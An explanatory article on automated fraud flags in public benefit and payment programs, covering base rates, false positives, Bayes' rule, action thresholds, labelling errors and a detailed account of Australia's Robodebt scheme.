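# Acting on automated fraud flags in public programs: base rates, false positives and how an AI analyst should report uncertainty

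## What is an automated fraud flag, and what can an agency do with it?

An automated fraud flag is a signal from a computer system that a case in a public program looks unusual or risky. The case may be a benefit claim, a tax return, a hospital bill or a small-business loan. The flag gives an official a reason to review the case but does not establish wrongdoing. Much of the trouble with these systems starts when an agency treats a flag as proof.

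Governments rely on automated flags because they can't inspect every payment by hand. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to around 24.3 million people, according to *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Some of the money goes to people who are not entitled to it, and some of those people lied to get it. An agency has to choose which cases to examine and decide how to treat each person while it investigates.

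### Anomaly, error, improper payment and fraud

An *anomaly* is a record that stands out from the others, though there may be nothing wrong with it. For example, a pharmacy's sales of an asthma drug might triple in a month because the only other pharmacy in town has closed.

An *error* is an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency. For example, a waiter might enter his take-home pay on a benefit form that asks for his pay before tax.

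An *improper payment* is one that the agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, whatever the cause. For example, a pension may be paid for the month after the pensioner's death because the family has not yet reported it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, explains in *Improper Payments and Fraud* (2023) that the category includes underpayments, payments without enough documentation to determine whether they were proper, and payments of the right amount to the right person through a process that broke a rule.

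*Fraud* is obtaining money or another benefit through willful misrepresentation. For example, a man commits fraud if he collects benefits by telling the benefits office that he lives alone when he lives with his wife, knowing that her salary would end his claim.

A waiter who misread the form and one who lied on it leave identical records, because in both cases the employer's figure is higher than the claimant's. A database seldom shows whether the claimant knew his figure was wrong. In the United States, agency officials may decide that a payment was improper, but only a court or another adjudicating body may decide that it was fraud, as GAO notes.

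Public debate often confuses improper payments with fraud. US agencies reported about $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025. GAO's *Improper Payments* (2026) divides the total into $153.1 billion of overpayments, $14.3 billion that agencies could not classify because documents were missing, $10.0 billion of underpayments and $8.4 billion of technical breaches. None of these figures measures fraud. Government Executive's *Agencies doled out $186B in improper payments last year, GAO says* (2026) made the same point amid daily news about the Trump administration's "war on fraud".

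The word "fraud" does not imply a single standard of proof. Specialists at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) check a sample of claims and classify an overpayment as fraud if the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on the claim and there is evidence, or only a suspicion, of fraudulent intent. By that test, 2.2% of British benefit spending in the year to March 2026 was overpaid because of fraud, 0.6% because of claimants' errors and 0.4% because of officials' errors. A court would presumably not uphold all of those suspicions. For one disability benefit, DWP counted £660 million of overpayments but left another £1.03 billion out of its headline figure, because it would not expect those claimants to know that they had a change to report.

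### Four kinds of system

*Data matching* compares two sets of records about the same people and flags the discrepancies. The US Treasury runs a matching service called Do Not Pay, which checks payments against lists of ineligible recipients, including the dead. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (January 2026), Sterling Thomas's testimony to a House subcommittee as GAO's chief scientist, describes a match of death records against recipients of a health insurance tax credit. It found more than 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4% of the total. A single match like this can produce flags of very different strength. In 7,000 instances the recorded death came before the enrollment, which is hard to explain innocently unless the death record is wrong. Most of the others may have died during the year, before anyone told the insurer.

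*Outlier rules* flag anything that meets criteria a person set in advance. A rule might flag a clinic that bills for more than 24 hours in a day, or thousands of applications that arrive close together with the same identifying details. Such rules can work well. The Small Business Administration checked its early pandemic loans with a tool that looked for fixed indicators and used no AI. Thomas reported that the agency identified $4.7 billion that had gone to ineligible recipients or unauthorized uses.

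A *risk score* comes from a statistical model that developers train on past cases with labels such as "fraud" or "no fraud", to find which features tend to go with each label. The model then scores each new case by how closely it resembles those labelled as fraud. Reviewers can also use scores to clear flagged cases. The same agency's loan-review contractor used a machine-learning tool to release batches of loans that an earlier screen had flagged but that scored as low risk.

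*Language models* can read caseworkers' notes, letters, invoices and medical reports, which the other systems mostly cannot use. An official can have one go through a file, point out contradictions and write up the result. An *AI analyst* is an AI system that examines records and writes up findings for the people who decide. Its flag consists of written reasoning, which a reader can check against the file. That is an advantage over a bare number, but the reasoning also looks much like the conclusion of an investigation. Officials at five federal agencies told GAO that data-security rules may prevent research on generative AI in some areas of their work.

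Several of the best-known scandals involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. A British check on child benefit compared claims with travel records. A simple method is easier to explain, but it can be just as wrong about a particular family as a complicated one, and the harm depends mostly on what the agency does with the result.

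### From a second look to a courtroom

Suppose a match shows that the waiter's employer reported more pay than he did. The agency's mildest response is to move his file up the queue for review. He never hears of it, and if the flag is wrong, the agency loses an hour of an official's time.

If the agency sends a letter asking for evidence, he has to find old payslips, perhaps from a restaurant that has since closed, and send them before a deadline. Satisfactory evidence ends the matter, but if the letter went to an old address, the agency may hold his failure to reply against him.

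A payment suspension withholds a recipient's money while the agency investigates, before it has made any finding. US law permits this in some programs under certain conditions. If the agency then clears the recipient, it can repay everything it withheld, but by then the recipient may have been evicted for missing rent.

In a debt notice, the agency claims that a recipient must repay benefits he has already spent, and it may collect by cutting his later benefits or taking his tax refund. Until then the agency was only asking him questions, but now he has to disprove a calculation that he may not be able to follow. Some people will pay a debt they do not owe. To correct the mistake later, the agency has to find and refund everyone who paid.

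A fraud penalty adds a charge on top of the debt and creates a record that he lied, which can shut him out of the program and count against him elsewhere. Under the US False Claims Act, for example, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty. Prosecution can send him to prison. Months or even years can pass between the charges and the outcome, according to GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024). If he loses his job while waiting, an acquittal does not restore it.

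Each step up this ladder does more harm to the person, but protection does not increase as steadily. A prosecutor has to prove the case before punishment begins, while an agency can often impose a suspension or send a debt notice before hearing from the person. Those middle steps are also the easy ones to automate, because a system that can flag ten thousand mismatches can also send a notice for each one.

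### The case for speed

Delay also costs money. Auditors call paying first and trying to recover the money later "pay and chase", and agencies usually recover little this way. DWP overpaid £9.9 billion in the year to March 2026 and recovered about £1.2 billion, some of it presumably from earlier years' overpayments. In *OMB says fraud losses 'in the hundreds of billions' annually*, Brett Rowland quotes David Walker, a former head of GAO, on money already paid: "you're probably not going to get it back."

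Organized fraud strengthens the argument, because a criminal group can take a great deal before anyone notices. GAO cites press reports of an alleged ring that billed Medicare, the US health program for older people, for more than $2 billion in medical equipment. The ring spread small charges over many patients and reportedly went undetected for about two years. Programs that let applicants vouch for their own eligibility are especially vulnerable to fraud. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a witness before the House Oversight Committee called this practice the "bane" of auditors, and officials from several inspectors general told GAO that such programs tend to have much higher rates of fraud.

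Early screening can also save large sums. The Internal Revenue Service credits its screening of tax returns with stopping $88 billion in invalid and potentially fraudulent refunds from 2018 through 2024, according to GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026).

Most of this evidence supports checking eligibility before the first payment. It is less directly relevant to whether an agency should stop paying someone who already depends on the money, where a mistake does more damage. The two policies share a rationale, and officials who adopt one can easily end up adopting the other.

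### How much fraud is there?

The most often cited US figure comes from GAO, which estimated in April 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. That is roughly 3% to 7% of federal obligations, the spending the government commits to.

GAO estimated those losses by simulation, not by a direct count. It gathered data for fiscal years 2018 through 2022 from twelve agencies that account for about 90% of obligations, and sorted the cases into three groups: fraud that a court or similar body had established, detected potential fraud, and undetected potential fraud. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws uncertain quantities at random to see how widely the results vary. In each of 1,000 runs, the model drew a number of cases for each agency from the range in the data, drew a loss for each case, and added up the losses. GAO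 reported the middle 90% of the totals.

Undetected fraud leaves no data, so GAO had to assume how much there was. Its main model assumed as many undetected cases as detected potential ones. GAO also tried twelve models of the relationship between the two and got broadly consistent totals. The treatment of detected cases is weaker, because they include allegations that investigators never fully pursued. To allow for false alarms, GAO treated between zero and half of these allegations as involving no loss, so at least half always counted as fraud.

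Courts confirmed between $4.4 billion and $7.3 billion of fraud a year over the same period. The low end of GAO's range is more than thirty times the higher figure. Some gap is expected because the confirmed total excludes settlements and is incomplete. For example, the Defense Department reported no confirmed fraud for 2021, while its own inspector general reported at least $1.1 billion.

The White House budget office (OMB), then under President Biden, called the estimate "not plausible". It excluded interest on the national debt and other spending it considered low-risk, and argued that the top of the range would then imply implausibly heavy fraud everywhere else. GAO replied that its percentages apply only to the government as a whole, and that the high end applies to conditions like those of the pandemic. The second reply is stronger, because the first doesn't resolve OMB's objection.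 If some large programs have little fraud, the others must have more to reach the same total, whether or not anyone publishes a rate for them. OMB under President Trump now puts annual losses in the "hundreds of billions", and GAO has no plans to update the estimate, Rowland reports. Tax fraud adds another $116 billion to $304 billion a year, according to a separate GAO estimate from September 2026.

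The range is reasonable evidence that fraud is a very large problem. It does not show how common fraud is in any one program, and GAO warns against using it that way. It is even less of a reason to believe a particular flag.

### What a flag can get wrong

Thomas told Congress in January 2026 that AI could help agencies find patterns in large volumes of data at a speed and scale not possible before. Most of his warnings were about the data. Records vary in quality between agencies, and a model trained on mislabeled past cases will give false results. If there are too many false results, staff could spend more time finding the system's mistakes than it saves them over older methods. He asked for reliable "ground truth" (past cases whose real outcome is known) and for a person to make the final decision.

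Verified outcomes are especially scarce for fraud. Courts confirm only a small part of what agencies suspect, so a model trained on past "fraud" cases is likely to learn largely from earlier suspicions.

Any flagging system, from a single rule to a language model, can produce four outcomes:

| | Fraud is present | Fraud is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the case** | True positive: the suspicion is right | False positive: an innocent person comes under suspicion |
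| **System does not flag it** | False negative: the fraud goes on unnoticed | True negative: an honest case passes undisturbed |

The waiter who misread his form belongs in the top right-hand cell. The agency did overpay him, so flagging him was correct if the system was meant to find improper payments, but wrong if it was meant to find fraud. An agency can make the same system appear accurate or inaccurate if it reports "hits" without saying whether it was looking for improper payments or fraud.

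An agency may learn of a false positive when a person whose payments were stopped by mistake complains or appeals. It finds a false negative, a fraud the system missed, only if someone checks a sample of unflagged cases, as DWP does for its yearly estimates. The share of flagged cases that are fraud depends heavily on how rare fraud is among all the cases checked.

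## Why can an accurate detector flag mostly innocent people?

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 benefit claimants, and 1% of them (the *base rate*) are committing fraud. That is 10,000 people, which leaves 990,000 who are not. The agency's system flags 90% of the people committing fraud (its *sensitivity*) and 5% of the people who are not (its *false positive rate*).

The system therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 49,500 of the 990,000 innocent people. Of the 58,500 people flagged, about 15% are fraudsters and about 85% are innocent. The 15% is the system's *precision*, the share of flags that are correct.

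Overall accuracy, the most familiar measure, means very little when fraud is rare. This system classifies 95% of claimants correctly, but one that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. Because there are 99 innocent people for every fraudster, even a small error rate among the innocent produces many false flags.

| | Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
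|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Fewer false alarms | 1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| More fraud | 20% | 5% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its original value raises precision to about 65%. Using the original system in a program where 20% of claimants cheat raises precision to about 82%. Because precision depends on where an agency uses the product, a vendor can't honestly quote a single figure for it.

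Real base rates vary this much within a single department. DWP estimates that 21 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, are overpaid, compared with 2 in 100 for the State Pension. If DWP used the imaginary system to look for overpayments of any kind, about 83% of its Universal Credit flags would be right, while about 27% of its State Pension flags would be.

### Two statements that sound alike

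The share of innocent people who are flagged is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. The system flags 49,500 of the 990,000 innocent claimants, or 5%, but those 49,500 people make up 85% of the 58,500 people flagged. A manager who hears "5% false positives" and concludes that a flagged person is 95% likely to be guilty has confused the two percentages. He could make this mistake even if every figure in the report were correct.

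*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examines iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project meant to detect lies from travelers' facial movements. Its developers reported that it caught 73.66% of liars and wrongly flagged 24.45% of truthful people. If 5% of travelers lie, only 13.69% of its flags would be right. If one in a thousand lies, only 0.3% would be. Even these results are generous, because the developers' rates came from an experiment with 32 people acting out assigned roles.

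Even a much more accurate system will flag mostly innocent people if its target is rare enough. The EU screens air passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. If this screening were 99.9% accurate, it would produce about 500,000 false positives a year, according to Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*. EU law requires a person to check each match, but neither the directive on this screening nor the EU's top court has addressed how many of the matches will be false.

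### The same result from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 1% chance of fraud is odds of 1 to 99: one guilty person for every 99 innocent ones. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often the flag appears in guilty cases than in innocent ones, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 90% ÷ 5% = 18. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99 after the flag, and 18 ÷ (18 + 99) is about 15%, as before. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 180, the odds become 180 to 99, and the probability is about 65%. With a false positive rate of 5% and a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4 and become 18 to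 4, a probability of about 82%.

The formula separates the strength of the evidence from the rarity of the offense. A likelihood ratio of 18 is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 15%. The result is still low because the starting probability was so low. A signal that appears equally often in guilty and innocent people has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. DWP spent £2.4 million over three years testing a voice-analysis lie detector before deciding it was not useful, as Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik recount.

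Risk scores can also mislead when a model is trained on data with a different base rate. Fraud cases are scarce, so developers sometimes train a model on a set in which half the cases are fraud. A score of 90% from such a model means odds of 9 to 1 in a population where half the people are guilty. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for converting such a score to a different base rate, assuming that guilty people have the same characteristics in both populations, and that innocent people do too. Where 1% of people are guilty, the odds become 9 to 99, so a person with a score of 90% has about an 8% chance of being guilty.

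### The likelihood ratio wall

The same formula can be used to work out how strong a flag must be to reach a given precision. Pollanen (2026) did this in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* for the risk tools that American courts use to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. In most places, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial. At a base rate of 1%, a "high risk" flag must be 99 times more common among people who will offend than among people who won't to be right half the time. The published evidence puts that ratio between 2 and 6 for existing tools.

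| Base rate of violent re-arrest | Precision with a likelihood ratio of 4 | People detained per violent offense prevented | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 6 | 19 |
| 3% | 11% | 9 | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 13 | 49 |
| 1% | 4% | 25 | 99 |

The gap is hard to close by adjusting the scores. Developers often recalibrate a model by rescaling its scores so that 10% of people with a score of 10% actually offend. This makes the scores more accurate but doesn't change how people are ranked, so each cutoff, once rescaled, still selects the same people and has the same likelihood ratio. AUC, the usual headline measure, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen offender above a randomly chosen non-offender. A model with an AUC of 0.70 might have a precision of about 70% where half the people offend and about 10% where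 3% do.

The mathematics is beyond dispute and, as Pollanen notes, standard in epidemiology. The evidence about existing tools is thinner. Pollanen calculates a likelihood ratio directly from only one public dataset, which covers 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, scored by a tool called COMPAS. The ratio was 4.3, and 47% of the "high risk" flags were right, at a base rate of 17.3%. Base rates measured among released defendants may understate the rate among all defendants, because judges detain the most dangerous ones, but doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% only lowers the required ratio from 32 to about 16.

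By the time a system flags a possible fraud, the fraud has either happened or not, and an investigator can check by getting a payslip, a lease or a bank statement. A court assessing the risk of future violence can only estimate a probability from the defendant's past, because the violence hasn't happened yet. Fraud cases often have evidence with a likelihood ratio in the hundreds. An automated flag usually isn't that strong, but an agency can use it to decide where to look for such evidence.

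### How sure should an agency be before it acts?

An agency that knows a flag has a 15% chance of being right still has to decide what to do about it. Call the cost of acting against an innocent person W, and the cost of leaving a fraud alone M. Let p be the probability that the flagged person is guilty. Acting does harm only if the person is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Doing nothing does harm only if the person is guilty, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M. Rearranged, this gives the lowest probability at which the agency should act:

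p* = cost of a wrongful action ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + cost of a missed fraud)

If stopping an innocent family's payments does four times as much harm as missing a fraud, then p* is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. A flag with a precision of 15% is far below that threshold.

Elkan derived a more general version of this formula and pointed out that the costs need not be money. The threshold can also be low enough that a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would harm the bank much more than annoying a customer.

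Each action has its own probability threshold. Suppose an unnecessary phone call does a twentieth as much harm as a missed fraud, counting the official's time and the claimant's worry. If a call always exposed the fraud, it would be worth making when the probability of fraud was above about 5%. If it exposed only half the frauds, the threshold would be about 9%. A flagged case has a 15% probability of fraud, which is above both thresholds, so the flag justifies a call but not a suspension.

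Doctors reason the same way. They may treat suspected malaria when it isn't very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains. When a further test is available, there are two thresholds. Doctors should test if the probability of disease falls between them, and treat without testing if it is above the higher one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits this refinement to Pauker and Kassirer.

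An agency can use the same arithmetic to work out how much more evidence it needs. After the flag, the odds of fraud are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. An 80% threshold requires odds of 4 to 1, so the phone call has to turn up something at least 22 times more common among fraudsters than among innocent people. A second flag that was as strong as the first and independent of it would raise the probability to 77%, still slightly below the threshold.

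The weak point of the formula is the cost ratio, a value judgment the agency has to make and defend. The fourfold ratio used here is only an illustration. A 15% flag would justify a suspension if a missed fraud did at least five and a half times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. That might be true of a criminal ring that could bill for millions before the end of the month, but it is hard to believe when the money at stake is a single household's rent.

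*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants and chooses how closely to check them and how harshly to punish those it catches. If the firm doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, it checks little and punishes severely, whereas a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less. A fraud unit judged only on the money it saves would have incentives similar to the firm's.

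Asking the public what error rate is acceptable may not correct this. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and found them willing to accept a false positive rate of 14.7% when screening air passengers. The researchers suggest that Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, but also ask whether people can properly weigh harm to someone else.

Accounting errors can also move the threshold. Suppose an agency counts £1,000 as a saving when it stops a fraud and as a loss when it misses one. In the fourfold example, this double counting lowers the threshold from 80% to 67%. Elkan found a mistake of the same general kind, costs measured from inconsistent baselines, in a widely used set of German credit data.

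### What makes real precision hard to know

The worked example gave the base rate and the error rates. A real agency has to estimate them, and most of the possible mistakes make its flags look more reliable than they are.

An agency usually learns the truth only about the cases it investigates, and it investigates the ones that look worst. Suppose its officials audit 1,000 suspicious claims and find fraud in 200. That 20% rate is correct for the audited claims, but if the agency applies it to all million claimants, it will expect 82% of the system's flags to be correct when only 15% are. A pilot doesn't necessarily show whether a system will work nationally. Britain piloted its child benefit check before the national rollout that failed.

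The remedy is to check a random sample, including people nobody suspects. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 13,043 randomly chosen claims for its 2026 estimates, about 0.05% of the claims in payment on the benefits it measured. Those reviews take many interviews, but they are a small part of the work that 58,500 flags would create.

A case may still be wrongly labelled after a completed investigation. DWP's reviewers need only suspect intent, and DWP warns that its estimates "are not a measure of proven fraud". Formal penalties are not fully reliable either. *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (Dunton, 2026) reports that DWP is refunding almost 200 penalties it issued between 2023 and 2025 to people suspected of benefit fraud, because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence".

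Officials can also disagree about who made a mistake. DWP sometimes records a claimant error when claimants misreport income from another benefit, even though its own records show what it pays them. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) argues that these are the department's errors. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26, on the benefits it measured, by failing to account for this income.

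If officials have recorded confused claimants as dishonest, a model trained on those records will learn to flag confused claimants, and testing it on more of the same records won't expose the problem. If 60 of every 100 flagged cases are labeled fraud but 20 of those 60 were honest mistakes, the agency will report a precision of 60% when the true figure is 40%. The problem is worse when the labels come from an earlier detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that the same rule then produces both the false cases and the real ones, so the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

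When claimants in DWP's sample don't engage with a review, the department stops their benefit and initially records the case as fraud, though it acknowledges in its method note that "Not all of these cases will be Fraud". Some of these claimants have found a job and no longer need the money. DWP therefore checks again later. If a person has reclaimed within four months in the same circumstances and at a similar rate, it removes the fraud label. If the person hasn't reclaimed and nobody had suspected fraud before the review, it classes the case as inconclusive and leaves it out of the estimate.

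These rules matter a lot when fraud is rare. In DWP's latest sample, 1.8% of cases had no effective review, for no known reason. If a program's true fraud rate were 1%, counting another 1.8% of people as fraudulent because they did not respond would nearly triple the apparent rate. DWP also changed how it treats Universal Credit claimants who later supply evidence they had failed to provide. That change alone removed £130 million of assumed fraud from the previous year's figures.

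False positives also accumulate when the same people are screened repeatedly. Suppose the agency runs its system every month with a 5% false positive rate, and each month's errors fall on innocent claimants at random. Within a year, 46% of innocent claimants will have been flagged at least once. Nearly all the fraudsters will have been flagged too, but they will make up only about 2% of the people flagged that year.

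More likely, many of the errors will fall on the same people every month, because whatever caused them, such as irregular pay, is still in those people's records. Fewer people are then wrongly flagged over the year, but an official may treat one person's twelve flags as separate pieces of evidence when they all repeat the same mistake.

Precision also falls as the agency removes fraudsters from the program. If it removes the 9,000 it caught in the first run and no new ones join, the second run will find about 900 of the remaining 1,000. Unless the agency has kept a record of whom it cleared, the second run will still flag 49,500 innocent people, and fewer than 2% of its flags will be right.

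Separate indicators can also share a cause. A wage record and a tax record may both contradict a claimant's form because an employer sent the same wrong figure to two departments. An analyst who multiplies the likelihood ratios of two such flags will report a 77% chance of fraud when the evidence supports only 15%. Naive Bayes, a common type of statistical model, treats indicators as independent among fraudulent claims and among honest ones. Elkan notes that its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, although it tends to rank cases in the right order. It may therefore be fine for choosing which file to review next, but quite unsafe for deciding whose payments to stop.

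A long list of coincidences can mislead even when they are independent. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagined a system that monitors 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. If the system flags anyone who matches at least 15, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. Each person's matches can look like proof of guilt, because the chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10³⁵.

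When the target is rare, such as a ring of 50 people, 226 false flags would make more than four-fifths of all flags wrong, even if the system caught all 50. In a program with 10,000 fraudsters, the same number of false flags would be a very good result. If the agency doubles the number of indicators to 2,000 and keeps the threshold at 15, the same formula gives about 83,000 false flags. And if the indicators are correlated, innocent people will match many of them more often than these figures suggest.

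### When the base-rate objection fails

The objection that most flags for rare fraud are wrong has little force in three situations, so it doesn't rule out all automated screening, though it is sometimes used that way.

Fraud may be common in the group the agency is examining. A thousand loan applications that share one bank account are not a random sample of the public, and if a fifth or a half of such applications are fraudulent, even a moderately good detector's flags will mostly be correct. The agency needs to estimate that rate from a fair sample of the group. It also must not count the same fact twice. If an application is in the high-risk group because of its shared bank account, a model's flag based on that account adds no new evidence. A group can also have a high rate of recorded offenses simply because authorities watched it more closely.

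If the signal is very specific, most flags can be right even when fraud is rare. If the imaginary system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of innocent people, its likelihood ratio would be 1,800, and about 95% of its flags would be right with a base rate of 1%. Some data matches may be this specific, such as one that finds a death recorded before the date of enrollment. But even that match is specific to an improper payment, not to fraud. The agency would have good reason to ask who enrolled the dead person, but it could have been a thief or a clerk using an old list.

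A precision of 15% is no argument against checking flagged files when the response to a flag takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If officials checked 58,500 files at random, they would expect to find 585 frauds, but by checking the 58,500 flagged files they find 9,000. An agency with a fixed number of investigators therefore finds about 15 times as many frauds. The false flags do little harm to innocent people as long as officials only compare records they already hold.

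A letter is a harder case because its effect depends on what the agency does when someone doesn't reply. Sending one costs the agency almost nothing, and most people can answer it in an evening. But if the agency stops the payments of everyone who fails to reply within two weeks, it has decided to suspend some of the 49,500 innocent people, those who miss the deadline because of slow mail, illness or an old address.

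## How did Australia's Robodebt turn data mismatches into debts?

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian program that demanded money from current and former welfare recipients based on a data match. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and sent people letters asking them to explain a discrepancy. Many people who didn't reply received a debt, and so did many who replied truthfully. The government later refunded or canceled the debts because the method behind them was unlawful.

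The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a formal public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The report made 57 recommendations. Most of its criticism concerns Human Services, the department that paid benefits and designed the program, and Social Services, the department responsible for benefits law and policy.

### From a tax record to a debt

Employers told the Australian Taxation Office how much they had paid each worker over the financial year. The Department of Human Services compared those figures with the income people had reported while receiving benefits. If the two disagreed, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.

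If he didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, or 26 fortnights. It then recalculated his benefit for each fortnight using the averaged income and recorded any excess as a debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview of the commission's report, describes each step.

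The averaging was the error, because Australian law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that help arrived when they had little or no work.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefit only for the fortnights without work, and correctly reports no earnings for them. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. Robodebt divides that total by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit.

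Suppose also that the benefit rules, simplified here, ignore the first A$300 of income in a fortnight and cut her benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$350. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate a debt of A$4,550, although she owes nothing. The 10% penalty that the program routinely added would bring the demand to A$5,005.

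Averaging gives the right answer when income is steady. Everyone in this table earned A$26,000 in the year, and the full benefit is A$900 a fortnight.

| Person | Real overpayment | Debt found by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Student who claims only when out of work and reports correctly | A$0 | A$4,550 |
| Worker who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, claims all year and reports no income | A$9,100 | A$9,100 |
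| Student who works for 13 fortnights, claims all year and reports no income | A$11,050 | A$9,100 |

The student who hid her earnings pays A$1,950 less than she owes, while the honest student gets a bill for A$4,550.

Human Services would not have solved the problem by pursuing only the largest mismatches, because those cases could also contain the largest errors. If the honest student had earned A$4,000 in each working fortnight, for example, her mismatch would have doubled to A$52,000 and her false debt would have risen to A$11,050. Officials needed to know the person's pay in each fortnight, which they could have found in payslips or employers' payroll records.

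Accurate employment dates would have helped some people. If the student's 13 working fortnights were consecutive and her employer had reported the exact dates, the system would have averaged her pay over only those fortnights and found no debt. But employers had to report only the financial year. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the commission.

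Human Services had evidence of the problem before the program began. In 2014, it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, but a method that is wrong this often is unsuitable for sending bills.

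The software also introduced errors. It sometimes counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared differently in two records, and sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared.

### What was new about the program

Human Services had matched tax records for years without scandal. It used to select the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Staff seldom used income averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income.

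After the online version went national in September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. A mismatch that an officer would previously have investigated could now become a debt without any officer looking at the file. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

The department planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 for each mismatch. The planners seem to have judged all the mismatches by the most suspicious ones and reasoned that so many discrepancies must conceal a great deal of debt. But officers had already reviewed about 20,000 of the worst files from each of those years, and the commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money.

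### Having to disprove a debt

Before Robodebt, an officer had to find evidence of a debt. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to find evidence that they did not owe the money.

Proving past earnings was often difficult. The letters covered earnings from up to five years earlier, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others refused to help. Some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

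The department also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online instead of calling. Letters to former recipients went to the addresses on file, which could be years out of date, or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

Replying could be as risky as not replying. The website showed people an employer's name and a yearly income and asked them to confirm both. Many did because the information was correct. Nobody warned them that the system would then average the income over the employment dates the employer had reported and use the result to calculate a debt. The debt notice didn't explain the calculation either.

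Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who had been given a chance to supply better information. This is partly reasonable, since an agency can't let people escape a real debt by ignoring its letters. But only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, and when most people don't respond, one person's silence is very weak evidence that they owe money. Human Services also had the legal power to get pay records from employers and had used it for years, but this took staff time.

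The 10% penalty had even less justification. To impose it, the department needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. Its lawyers seem to have assumed that a debt calculated by averaging was proof of that failure. The honest student would have had to pay the penalty for not reporting earnings she never had.

### Collection and harm

If a person still receiving benefits didn't arrange repayment within 28 days of the debt notice, the department began deducting money from their payments. It could also order a bank or the tax office to hand over a former recipient's savings or tax refund. Computers generated the vast majority of those orders, according to passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The government could also stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. It used private debt collectors too, and some people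 first learned of their debt when a collector called.

Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when the government took A$11,500 from her bank account, even though she had already agreed to a payment plan. She told a reporter that she then could not afford medical care for her sick daughter (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026).

The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the program. It discussed a third death that appeared to result from a discrepancy letter, and was confident that there had been others. Nobody has a reliable count of these deaths, and the commission accepted that one would be hard to produce. Other witnesses described anxiety, shame and a lasting distrust of government. One employee developed post-traumatic stress disorder after hearing several suicide attempts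 over the phone.

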